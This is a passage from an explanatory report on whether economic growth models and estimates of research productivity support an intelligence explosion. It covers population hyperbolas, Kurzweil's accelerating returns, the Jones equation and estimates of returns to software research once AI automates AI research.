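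population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The formula's typical error was about 7%. It divides by zero late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs, in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), that Heinz von Foerster and his coauthors chose Friday 13 November because it was von Foerster's birthday. World population in autumn 2026 was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

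The formula worked well for about thirty years after publication. It began to fail around 1993, the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs, although the population's growth rate had peaked in the 1960s. The failure was delayed because the formula gives only 2.8 billion people for 1960, when the real number was 3.0 billion. The curve took decades to overtake the real population, which was growing more slowly than the formula predicted. For 2020 the formula gives nearly 27 billion, more than three times the real number.

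Kremer explained the break by dropping the assumption that the population adjusts instantly. Hyperbolic growth requires the population to grow ever faster, but people can have only so many children. Eventually technology improves faster than the population can grow, and output per person rises. At low incomes, the extra income helps more children survive. At higher incomes, parents' time becomes more valuable and education costs more, so people have fewer children. After about 1960, better technology made people richer without making the population grow faster.

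Von Foerster and colleagues recommended an average of just over two children per family. They expected this to need a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", and mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one suggestion. Cohen's criticism that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing smaller families is therefore not quite fair, although in most countries people did have fewer children without such a mechanism.

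People still have ideas, and ideas still raise output, but extra output no longer leads to more inventors, because people have fewer children as they get richer. Machine researchers could restore that link. A company that earns more can buy more computers and run more machine researchers on them, without waiting the twenty years a person takes to grow up.

Romer also took for granted that a skill is tied to one person, which would not be true of machine researchers. He pointed out that a design is non-rival but the ability to add is not, because it belongs to one human body. Training a second person to add takes as much effort as training the first, and each person's skill is lost when they die. The owner of a trained program can copy its skills like a design. Running each copy still takes hardware, which is rival, so the number of machine researchers would depend on computing power instead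 of births.

Sandberg reviewed several models of what might happen next, including one from 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. It assumes that machines have just become capable of computer science research. Money buys machine researchers, and more researchers make the price of computing fall faster. Suppose that human researchers alone would double the computing power per dollar every four years. If the yearly budget at first buys machines equal to the whole human research community, growth becomes infinite in about four and a half years. With a hundredth of that budget, it takes about 21 years, less than five times as long.

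The roboticist Hans Moravec modeled humans and machines doing research together, and found there would be little warning before computer speed became infinite. In his model, human researchers alone would improve computers at a steady exponential rate, and machines contribute in proportion to their speed. If people alone would double computer speed every 18 months, machines add only about 1% to the research effort ten years before speed becomes infinite, and match the human contribution just 18 months before. Moravec thought his assumption about how knowledge improves computers was far too optimistic, but he found that much weaker assumptions could also lead to infinite speed.

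Hanson assumed less than either of them. In a 1998 model, he kept the pace of technological progress fixed and let machines replace workers as computers got cheaper. Even without recursive self-improvement, the economy in the model grew at least ten times as fast as it does now, doubling in months, partly because factories can make machines whenever employers want them. All three models assume that machines can fully replace people.

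### Intelligence as a function of knowledge

Population does not appear in the simplest model of an intelligence explosion. It has only knowledge, K, and intelligence, I. Intelligence is the rate at which knowledge grows, and it depends in turn on how much knowledge there already is:

dK/dt = I = f(K)

The outcome depends on the function f, which describes how well a mind can use what it knows to make itself better at finding things out. In the table, knowledge and intelligence both start at 1, and each unit of intelligence adds 0.1 units of knowledge a year.

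| Intelligence is | Intelligence after 50 years | Intelligence after 100 years | Knowledge after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| The cube root of knowledge | 2.1 | 2.8 | 21 |
| The square root of knowledge | 3.5 | 6 | 36 |
| Proportional to knowledge | 148 | about 22,000 | about 22,000 |
| The square of knowledge | infinite in year 10 | | |

If I = √K, intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If I rises more slowly with K, for example as its cube root, each year's gain is smaller than the last. If I rises faster than √K but less than proportionally to K, the yearly gains grow but the percentage growth rate falls. Growth is exponential if I is proportional to K and hyperbolic if I is proportional to a higher power of K, as in the equation for algorithmic efficiency.

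Knowledge keeps growing in all of these cases, even when intelligence is constant. A civilisation should therefore keep gaining abilities even if its members never become cleverer, although this growth would not be runaway.

History gives some evidence about f for human minds. If knowledge alone could cause runaway growth in technology, without a growing population, technology's growth rate should have risen faster and faster. Kremer noted that annual growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% during the nineteenth century, but certainly did not rise by another 1.5 percentage points in the twentieth. He concluded that, for a given population, technology grows at most in proportion to its level. The runaway growth before 1960 came from the increase in population.

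This is evidence against the view that knowledge alone leads to a singularity. But we can't infer from the record of human research how steep f would be for an AI that could redesign itself.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil thinks acceleration began long before humans existed and did not end in 1960. According to his law of accelerating returns, progress is exponential because evolution uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones. The exponential rate itself also rises, because a process attracts more resources as it becomes more effective. He applies the law to living things and to technology, which he regards as a continuation of biological evolution.

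His equations, as Sandberg gives them, are short. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V their power for a given cost. More knowledge gives better computers, and better computers add to knowledge:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds the resources devoted to computation, N, and assumes that they also grow exponentially. The equation becomes dW/dt = c₁c₂NW, so the percentage growth rate of knowledge is proportional to N. If N doubled every ten years, knowledge that was growing at 2% a year would be growing at 4% a year after one decade and 8% after two. This is double exponential growth, which never becomes infinite.

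Sandberg saw no reason why N should grow at a fixed rate, independent of progress in computing. If better computers made the world richer, people would have more to spend on computation, which would raise N. Any such feedback would make the equations reach infinity in finite time. Kurzweil ruled this out in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge because he found infinite information too implausible. The equations rest on the assumptions that knowledge and computers are proportionally related and that N grows steadily, so they are a statement of Kurzweil's law, not evidence for it.

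Kurzweil's evidence comes mainly from two kinds of chart. One kind tracks the falling cost of computation, which is well documented but concerns only one technology. The other covers the whole history of life, using milestones such as the first cells, the first mammals, language, farming, printing and the computer. For each milestone, he plots how long ago it happened against the time until the next one. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

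An obvious problem is that somebody has to choose the milestones. Sandberg mentions an extreme case, in which Gerald Hawkins fitted a formula to five great shifts in human thinking. Each gap between shifts was a quarter as long as the one before, and the series converged on 2053.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, raised a deeper objection in 2006. He argued that a chart of this kind always makes the present look like the moment when everything comes together. People remember recent events in more detail, and for that reason alone somebody might list important events from a million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. Each gap is then exactly nine-tenths of the time from the earlier event to the present, so the points form a straight line. Somebody with the same habits in the year 1000 would have drawn the same line ending in the year 1000. The line also has to come down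 because the gap after a milestone can't be longer than the time from that milestone to today.

Kurzweil was accused of picking milestones to suit his theory, so he plotted 15 lists that other people had made, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan. All of them showed roughly the same trend. This is a good answer to that accusation, but it doesn't answer Kelly's objection, because all 15 lists come from people living at the same time, who know more about the recent past than the distant past. Theodore Modis, a physicist whose collection Kurzweil had used, also disputed that the lists were independent.

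The population hyperbola withstands Kelly's objection much better. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures available to him, could have predicted their date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If the curve always pointed to the time at which it was drawn, Charlemagne's prediction would have been more than 1,200 years too early. Population growth therefore did accelerate, and Kurzweil's milestones add little to the evidence for it.

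Modis had another explanation for accelerating change. Many things grow along an S-curve, fast at first and then more slowly as they approach a ceiling. When a quantity is at 5% of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still 95% of what it was at the start, so its early growth is very hard to tell from an exponential. Modis fitted an S-curve to his own milestones and found that the present was about halfway up, so the pace of change should soon begin to fall. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of great shifts was doubling every decade.

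Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. But he expects a new one to take over when the old one reaches its limits, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes, and progress across the whole sequence to stay exponential. This has happened several times in computing, so it is a reasonable guess that it will happen again, but nothing guarantees that a replacement exists or that someone will find it in time. If two people can predict a slowdown and a runaway from the same milestones, we can't use those milestones alone to tell which is coming.

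### Steady growth with sudden jumps

In 1998 Hanson fitted estimates of total world output over two million years with three exponential modes of growth, rather than a smooth acceleration or a single S-curve. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Sandberg reports that a hyperbola fitted these data less well.

In Hanson's version, the growth rate jumps occasionally rather than rising steadily as knowledge accumulates. The economy grows at a nearly constant rate for a very long time, until some new way of living makes it grow 150 to 250 times as fast. If each period of nearly constant growth lasts for about the same number of doublings, the next one should begin sometime in the twenty-first century.

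The 6.3-year doubling time is a weak point because it implies growth of almost 12% a year, which the world economy has never sustained. Hanson later put the doubling time at about 15 years. Kremer's model has the advantage of including a mechanism, and it passed a separate test on the isolated landmasses. But his data are not decisive either. He found no break in the relationship at 1800 when he used all his data, but he did find one when he left out the years after 1960.

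If Kremer is right, AI that restores the link between output and the number of researchers should be enough to restart the acceleration. If Hanson is right, faster growth depends on a new invention as important as farming. Past growth would let us estimate the size of that jump, but not predict whether a particular technology such as AI will cause it.

### What economic statistics show

Recent economic growth does not look like the approach to a singularity. Robert Gordon, an economist who expects slow growth to continue, made the best-known case for this in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He used growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of economic growth not explained by more workers, better education or more equipment. In the United States, it averaged about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and only 0.6% from 1970 to 1994. The internet brought it back to about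 1% for ten years, then it fell to 0.4%. Gordon thinks growth slowed because electricity, the combustion engine and running water changed life in ways that can happen only once.

Official figures probably miss some of the value of free digital services, but only an enormous error could make Kurzweil's acceleration look like this slowdown. Computers improved very quickly throughout the period, but the economy as a whole did not. The slowdown is easier to reconcile with Kremer's more general model. It predicts that once better technology no longer produces more inventors, the growth rate of technology will stabilize, and will fall if population growth slows.

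William Nordhaus looked for signs of a coming singularity in economic data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He reasoned that cheap computing can cause runaway growth across the whole economy only if it can replace other inputs, including workers. If it can, capital such as machines and software should receive a growing share of income, and productivity growth should speed up. Most of the signs he looked for were missing. Capital's share of income had risen, but so slowly that he put any singularity about a century or more away.

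Nordhaus used data from before the current wave of AI, and investment in computing has since become huge. Computing equipment and software made up 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but 92% of the growth in output, according to a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman reported in Fortune (2025). Furman cautioned that growth would not have been close to zero without this investment, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower.

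In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) has since made a proper estimate using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. He found that building data centres had raised American output by only about 0.3%. Spending on them had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of output, but about three-quarters of that extra money went on imports. Including the rise in share prices brought the effect to about 0.6%. These figures measure the effect of extra spending, which could also come from a boom in building hotels. They do not measure the loop in the singularity hypothesis.

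The loop would have to appear in productivity, where Furman sees signs that are "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and two other Federal Reserve economists also found only a small effect so far. They think the recent rise in American productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI. The Washington think tank CSIS found in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that most of the apparent technology boom disappears after correcting for changes in working hours and in how intensively firms use their workers and equipment.

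These findings are strong evidence against the idea that the whole economy is already accelerating. They are much weaker evidence against a later intelligence explosion, because AI research is a tiny part of the economy and could speed up a great deal before national statistics showed any change. In Moravec's model, too, the effect of machine researchers is only 1% ten years before the end.

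## Why new ideas become harder to find

American productivity growth slowed even as research effort rose sharply. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that from 1948 to 2014 the number of researchers grew by about 5% a year, while total factor productivity grew by only 1.4%. By 2014 there were almost thirty times as many researchers as in 1948. In Romer's equation, the growth rate of productivity is proportional to the number of researchers, so it should have risen about thirtyfold too. Many economists conclude from this mismatch that new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. If that is also true for machine researchers, it is the main obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

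### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones pointed out the conflict between Romer's equation and the data in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). He replaced the equation with a more general one:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and the constant δ sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Some researchers duplicate one another's work or race for the same discovery, so λ is probably below 1. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%.

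The exponent β describes how much harder research gets as technology advances. If β is 0 and λ is 1, this is Romer's equation, in which existing ideas help produce new ones in full proportion. If β is between 0 and 1, existing ideas still help, but less than proportionately. If β is 1, the help and the added difficulty cancel out, so a fixed team adds the same amount to technology every year. If β is above 1, the team adds less each year.

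With a fixed number of researchers, this is the growth equation from the start of the report, with p = 1 − β. Any β above zero therefore makes growth slower than exponential. If technology starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate g, the solution is:

A = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

With β = 1 and initial growth of 2% a year, growth is down to 1% after 50 years and 0.67% after 100.

Technology can grow at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps rising. The gain from extra researchers has to cancel the added difficulty of finding new ideas, which happens when λ times the growth rate of the number of researchers (L) equals β times the growth rate of technology (A). The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In Kremer's model, population could grow hyperbolically despite diminishing returns because better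 technology kept increasing the number of inventors.

### Research effort and its results

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results in several parts of the economy. They defined research productivity as the percentage growth rate of the result divided by the number of researchers. They usually estimated that number by dividing research spending by skilled workers' wages, so that a pay rise would not look like more research. They left out fields where they could not match results to the research behind them. For example, the price of light fell because of work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to count all the relevant research.

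| Field | Result measured | Annual fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Number of transistors on a chip | about 7% |
| Crops | Yields of corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton | about 5% |
| Medicine | Years of life saved from cancer and heart disease | about 5% |
| Companies | Growth in sales, staff, market value and revenue per worker | about 10% |
| Whole US economy | Total factor productivity | about 5% |

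Crop yields kept rising by about 1.5% a year, but only because seed research expanded. For medicine, the economists measured research effort by counting scientific papers and clinical trials. *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017), a summary from Stanford University, reports that research productivity rose at some publicly traded American firms but fell steadily and rapidly at more than 85% of those studied. The economists concluded that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

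Chip development shows how steady progress can hide rising difficulty. Chip density doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. We can use the Jones equation to estimate what would have happened without the extra researchers. If λ is 1, the data imply a β of about 0.2. A research force that stayed at its 1971 size would then have made chips about 1,000 times as dense by 2014, instead of about 3 million times. Kurzweil's charts of falling computing costs therefore reflect growing research effort as well as accumulating knowledge.

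Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected that exponential growth is an odd standard for judging whether ideas have become harder to find. By its count, chip density had doubled 25 times, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as many transistors as the first. It is hardly surprising that this would take a couple of dozen times as many researchers. Other critics, whom Erdil and colleagues cite, argue that the result for chips does not hold under other reasonable measures of research effort. Even if the 18-fold rise in research effort is right, it shows a collapse in productivity only if progress is measured in percentages.

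β avoids some of this argument because it compares the added difficulty with the progress made. In chips, the number of researchers doubled about four times while density doubled about 21 times, so r is about 5. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of 3.1, which makes r about 0.3. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but extra research brought far more improvement in chips. The prospects for an intelligence explosion depend heavily on which of the two AI research resembles.

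Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, restate the Jones model in terms of elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. With a fixed number of researchers, growth accelerates only if 1% more technology raises the amount of new progress by more than 1%. They cite Bloom and colleagues as evidence that this elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Past estimates for software and AI are also below 1, unless AI adds to the research effort. The philosopher David Thorstad relies on the same pattern of diminishing returns in his case against the singularity hypothesis.

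### Easy ideas and long educations

One explanation is that researchers take the easy ideas first. The first antibiotics came from common moulds and soil bacteria, while later drugs had to improve on medicines that already worked well.

The other common explanation is what the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. Each generation has to learn more before it can add anything new. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009), he found that American inventors were getting their first patents at a later age, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. This is what we would expect if there is more and more to learn before reaching the frontier. A longer education leaves fewer years for research, and specialists have to spend time coordinating with one another.

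Ideas could also become more plentiful. *Complexity and Growth* (Benzell and Brynjolfsson, 2020) cites Martin Weitzman's observation that new ideas are often combinations of old ones. A hundred ideas make 4,950 possible pairs, and two hundred make 19,900. But somebody has to work out which pairs are any good, and Weitzman thought that this work, rather than a shortage of possible combinations, would eventually limit growth.

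The burden of knowledge should be much lighter for machines, because a developer can train a model once, on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and then copy it. One model can also combine knowledge that people divide among many specialists. Some of the burden remains, because researchers leave much of what they know unwritten and training on more material takes more computing power.

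Machines face the same shortage of easy ideas as human researchers, because the difficulty lies in the subject itself. Once the obvious improvements to an algorithm have been found, only harder ones remain for people and machines alike. A more capable researcher may find the next improvement sooner, but in the Jones equation this is equivalent to adding researchers and leaves β unchanged.

AI researchers might duplicate more or less work than human researchers do. A million copies of one model might all try the same idea first, which would make λ very low. But they could also share results immediately and divide up the work, whereas people at rival firms often repeat one another's experiments in secret.

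Nobody has established how much each cause contributes to the measured decline. *Against the Burden of Knowledge* adds that scientific institutions may waste the extra money they receive, or that good ideas may face growing barriers before they become products. If waste explains most of the decline, machine researchers could perhaps avoid it, but being able to read everything will help them much less if the main cause is a shortage of easy ideas.

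### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves applied a similar argument to AI in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an article in *MIT Technology Review*. They were responding to Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because someone also had to write the software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* identifies three ways to produce that software in their argument: understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building an intelligence from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected all three to take too long.

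Allen and Greaves's main argument was the "complexity brake", the idea that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. They thought this was especially true of the brain, where evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. In *The Complexity Brake*, Kling saw the same pattern in cancer research and macroeconomics.

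Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* links the complexity brake to a calculation by the neuroscientist Christof Koch. He calculated that working out all the possible interactions among 2 million neurons in the visual cortex would take about 10 million years, even if the technology improved as fast as Moore's law. Checking every combination is therefore impractical, but scientists rarely need to do so. If the brain consists of modules whose parts interact mostly with each other, the number of combinations falls enormously.

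Kurzweil (2011) answered a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen seemed not to have read his book. He accepted that individual discoveries are unpredictable, but argued that their combined result can still be regular, just as a gas behaves predictably although its molecules don't. He also disputed the claim that every brain structure has its own design, arguing that the genome is far too small to specify all those designs. He had made the same argument earlier in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, estimating that the human genome contains only 30 to 100 million bytes of information once repetition is removed.

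The genome argument is evidence against the idea of billions of separate designs. It doesn't show that the design is easy to discover, since a short computer program can be extremely hard to find. A brain also gets much of its final structure from experience rather than from the genome.

Kurzweil also cited an example of rapid progress in software. Between 1988 and 2003, better algorithms made one production-planning problem about 43,000 times faster to solve, on top of a roughly thousandfold gain from hardware. The problem used linear programming, a standard method for finding the best way to allocate resources. But in the survey of linear programming that Erdil and colleagues use, software became only about nine times as efficient between 1998 and 2018. That is a doubling time of more than six years, compared with about one year in Kurzweil's example. The tests are different, and Kurzweil's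 single problem may have improved unusually fast, but the comparison suggests that progress slowed rather than accelerated.

Allen and Greaves thought that the software needed for a singularity would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. Developers have since built very capable AI systems by training neural networks on huge amounts of data, without that understanding. The "complexity brake" may still describe neuroscience well, but AI researchers have avoided much of it. AI Impacts had noticed a related weakness in the argument. Even if progress is slow and a field has a long way to go, we can't tell without numbers whether it will reach its goal by a particular date.

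### How well anyone can measure the difficulty

In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner found that patents per person in the United States peaked in 1915, and that major innovations per person worldwide peaked in 1873. This is weak evidence about how hard ideas are to find. Patent counts change when the law changes, and a patent on a trivial gadget counts as much as one on the transistor. Dividing by the whole population also doesn't account for how many people were doing research.

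More formal estimates vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects earlier studies, several of them based on patents, that put the exponent on existing knowledge, 1 − β, anywhere from 0.02 to 1.44. At 0.02, old ideas barely help researchers find new ones. If the exponent is above 1, as in the highest estimate, β is negative and even a fixed number of researchers would produce infinite technology in finite time.

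Erdil and colleagues show why the two exponents are hard to estimate separately. If the number of researchers grows at a steady 5.15% a year and productivity at 1.41%, as in the American data, then λ = 1 with β = 3.65 fits exactly as well as λ = 0.5 with β = 1.83. Steady trends therefore determine only the ratio r = λ/β, which is about 0.27 in both cases. The real series vary around their trends, but their correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of data contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations.

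The same data don't establish that more researchers caused more growth. Erdil and colleagues could not statistically reject a λ of zero, which would mean the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Few people would believe that λ is zero, but the failure to reject it means the estimate of β for the whole economy depends on assuming that Bloom and colleagues counted the right researchers.

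Better data exist for Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. The program's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but a full statistical fit gives about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This time the research input had a detectable effect. However, developers may run more tests when they expect progress, which would make the tests partly a result of good prospects.

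For each of four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement, which they compared with the number of people publishing on the subject.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
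| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Even these wide ranges assume that the Jones equation is right and that the number of authors is a good measure of research effort. They suggest that research has brought larger returns in software than in the economy as a whole. But only the range for logic programs lies entirely above 1, the value that becomes critical once software does its own research.

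## When AI does the research: the condition for runaway growth

In the Jones equation, a fixed team of researchers makes ever slower percentage progress whenever β is above zero. Economies have made up for this by adding researchers, each of whom takes decades to educate. An AI company could get more researchers from its own discoveries. If a better algorithm lets an AI researcher do the same work with half the compute, the company can run twice as many on the computers it already has.

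### Researchers made of software

Suppose that AI can do every part of AI research as well as people can. The amount of research labour, L, is then the compute that runs the AI researchers, C, multiplied by their efficiency, A:

L = C × A

Putting this into the Jones equation, dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β), gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the company buys no more computers, C stays fixed and δC^λ is a constant, k. This leaves the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, with:

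p = 1 + λ − β

With a fixed team of people, the growth exponent p is 1 − β. Replacing the people with software raises it to 1 − β + λ, because each advance then adds researchers as well as making the next advance harder to find. Growth accelerates if the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty, which happens when λ is larger than β. In that case, p and the returns to research, r = λ/β, are both above 1. For any positive β, the tests p > 1 and r > 1 agree, because p = 1 + β(r − 1).

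The table shows three cases in which the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| λ | β | r | p | Time for ten doublings | Growth rate after ten doublings | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 7.5 years | Twice the initial rate | Infinite after about 15 years |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 8.6 years | 1.4 times the initial rate | Infinite after about 29 years |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 20 years | A quarter of the initial rate | Growth continues but keeps slowing |

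In the first case, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. This is runaway growth, but it accelerates slowly at first. After ten doublings, the software is about a thousand times as efficient and its growth rate has only doubled. After 13 years, it is a billion times as efficient and growing eight times as fast as at the start. The equation reaches infinity two years later, but software might well hit a physical limit before it became a billion times as efficient.

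The first two cases have the same r, but one takes twice as long as the other to reach infinity. So r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. That makes the speed hard to estimate, because Erdil and colleagues found that the ratio of λ to β can usually be estimated much more precisely from data than either number separately.

Papers on this subject also use the letter r for two different things. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, uses it for λ/β, while the philosopher Toby Ord uses it for the exponent p in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The threshold is 1 in both cases, so the two are easy to confuse. If r is 3, each doubling takes 24% less time than the last under Epoch AI's definition, assuming λ is 0.6, and 75% less under Ord's.

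### Automation without an explosion

In the third case, AI does all of the research and machines keep designing better machines, but progress still slows down because each improvement adds too few researchers to make up for the growing difficulty of the work. Good was therefore wrong to write that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues make the same criticism.

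Progress could still be extremely fast for a while, because automation might add a lot of research labour all at once. Suppose that software efficiency has been doubling every year, and AI suddenly multiplies the company's research labour by 100. If λ is 0.6, progress immediately becomes about 16 times as fast, and if β is 0.8, it then starts to slow down. Software would still become about 330 times as efficient in the first year, and a million times as efficient by the time growth fell back to its old pace, nearly seven years after the labour was added. People living through this would probably call it an explosion, even though p is below 1.

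The size of the first jump may therefore matter as much as the growth exponent, at least for the first few years. A company with a p of 1.1 and no initial jump would take 7.5 years to make its software a thousand times as efficient. The company in the example above, with a p of 0.8, would do it in less than a year and a half.

In all of these calculations, the AI researchers become more efficient to run, and so more numerous, but no more intelligent. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", and points out that nobody has yet modelled an intelligence explosion proper. He suggests that the model gives something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and presumably would when that helped more than improving efficiency. This is reasonable, but the bound fails if the model exaggerates what a larger number of researchers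 can do.

### What estimates of r imply

Erdil and colleagues' central estimates of r were above 1 for four kinds of software, but only 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish. If the errors are normally distributed, there is roughly a one in eight chance that the true value for Stockfish is above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this research, gives more weight to the chess result because its data are much better. It concludes that r for software could plausibly be above 1, but that the evidence for runaway growth in software alone is not strong.

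One problem is that these studies measure different kinds of efficiency. The equation L = C × A depends on how much compute it takes to run an AI researcher. The computer vision data show how much compute it takes to train a system, and the reinforcement learning data show how much experience a system needs to learn. A discovery that halves the compute needed to train a model doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to run it. A company could use the saved compute to train a more capable model, but the simple equation doesn't account for that.

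Hardware also improved about as fast as software during the periods these studies cover. Epoch AI suspects that the two depend on each other, because faster computers let researchers try more complex algorithms. If so, the past record overstates how much software would improve on a fixed set of computers, even with unlimited researchers.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used these estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research nonprofit Forethought. They argued that once AI automates AI research, the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, so that progress would speed up without new chips. The evidence supports little more than that possibility, since the best single estimate is slightly below the threshold and each of the others rests on one average growth rate.

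Later that year, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimated how far such a process would go. Its model depends on three uncertain quantities.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| How much faster software progress becomes when AI first takes over all the research | 2 to 32 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| How much more efficient software can become before it reaches its limits | a million to 10 million billion times |

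They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years' progress at about 20%. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, when companies were both improving their software and buying far more compute. In the model, all of the gains come from software.

These figures fall between growth that fizzles out and the overnight transformation that some people expect from an intelligence explosion. Three years of progress in one year would be a huge change for any company or government trying to keep up, but it would not take AI from human level to the limits of physics within a day.

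A commenter on the website LessWrong objected that half the inputs to one of the main estimates came from asking five employees of AI labs to guess, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. Davidson and Houlden had themselves called the work speculative, but I. J. Good's problem remains in a milder form. Their range for r runs from a rapid slowdown to a rapid runaway, so the probabilities mostly reflect how they spread their guesses across that range. The model is more useful for showing that the result depends on the initial jump and the distance to the limits as well as on r.

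### How many researchers can work at once

The Jones equation also assumes that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast. If efficiency had been doubling every year, it would then double about every two hours.

The economist Phil Trammell thinks this is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), he imagines a factory that makes robots. No matter how many engineers join the staff, they will not double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, and some of these steps have to wait for others.

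Trammell therefore adds a quantity that he calls parallelization technology, which covers everything that lets people or machines divide up research, work on it simultaneously and combine the results. Software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of using them. There are three possible outcomes when r is above 1:

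1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, growth runs away just as in the simple model.
2. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still runs away, but later.
3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate forever.

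If r is below 1, growth on fixed inputs doesn't run away in Trammell's model either. An r above 1 is therefore necessary for that, but not sufficient.

Machines should be much easier to coordinate than people, but this may be a large one-time gain. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied, since a neural network is far easier to alter than a brain.

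Trammell thinks past research gives little guidance here, because a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for the same length of time. Researchers could then see at what number additional agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. He still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he objects to forecasting its date from past growth rates alone.

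### Adding up the feedback loops

The equation L = C × A applies only when AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general method that also works when people and AI do research together. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it helps to produce. The strength of each arrow is an elasticity. A feedback loop is a path of arrows that returns to its starting point.

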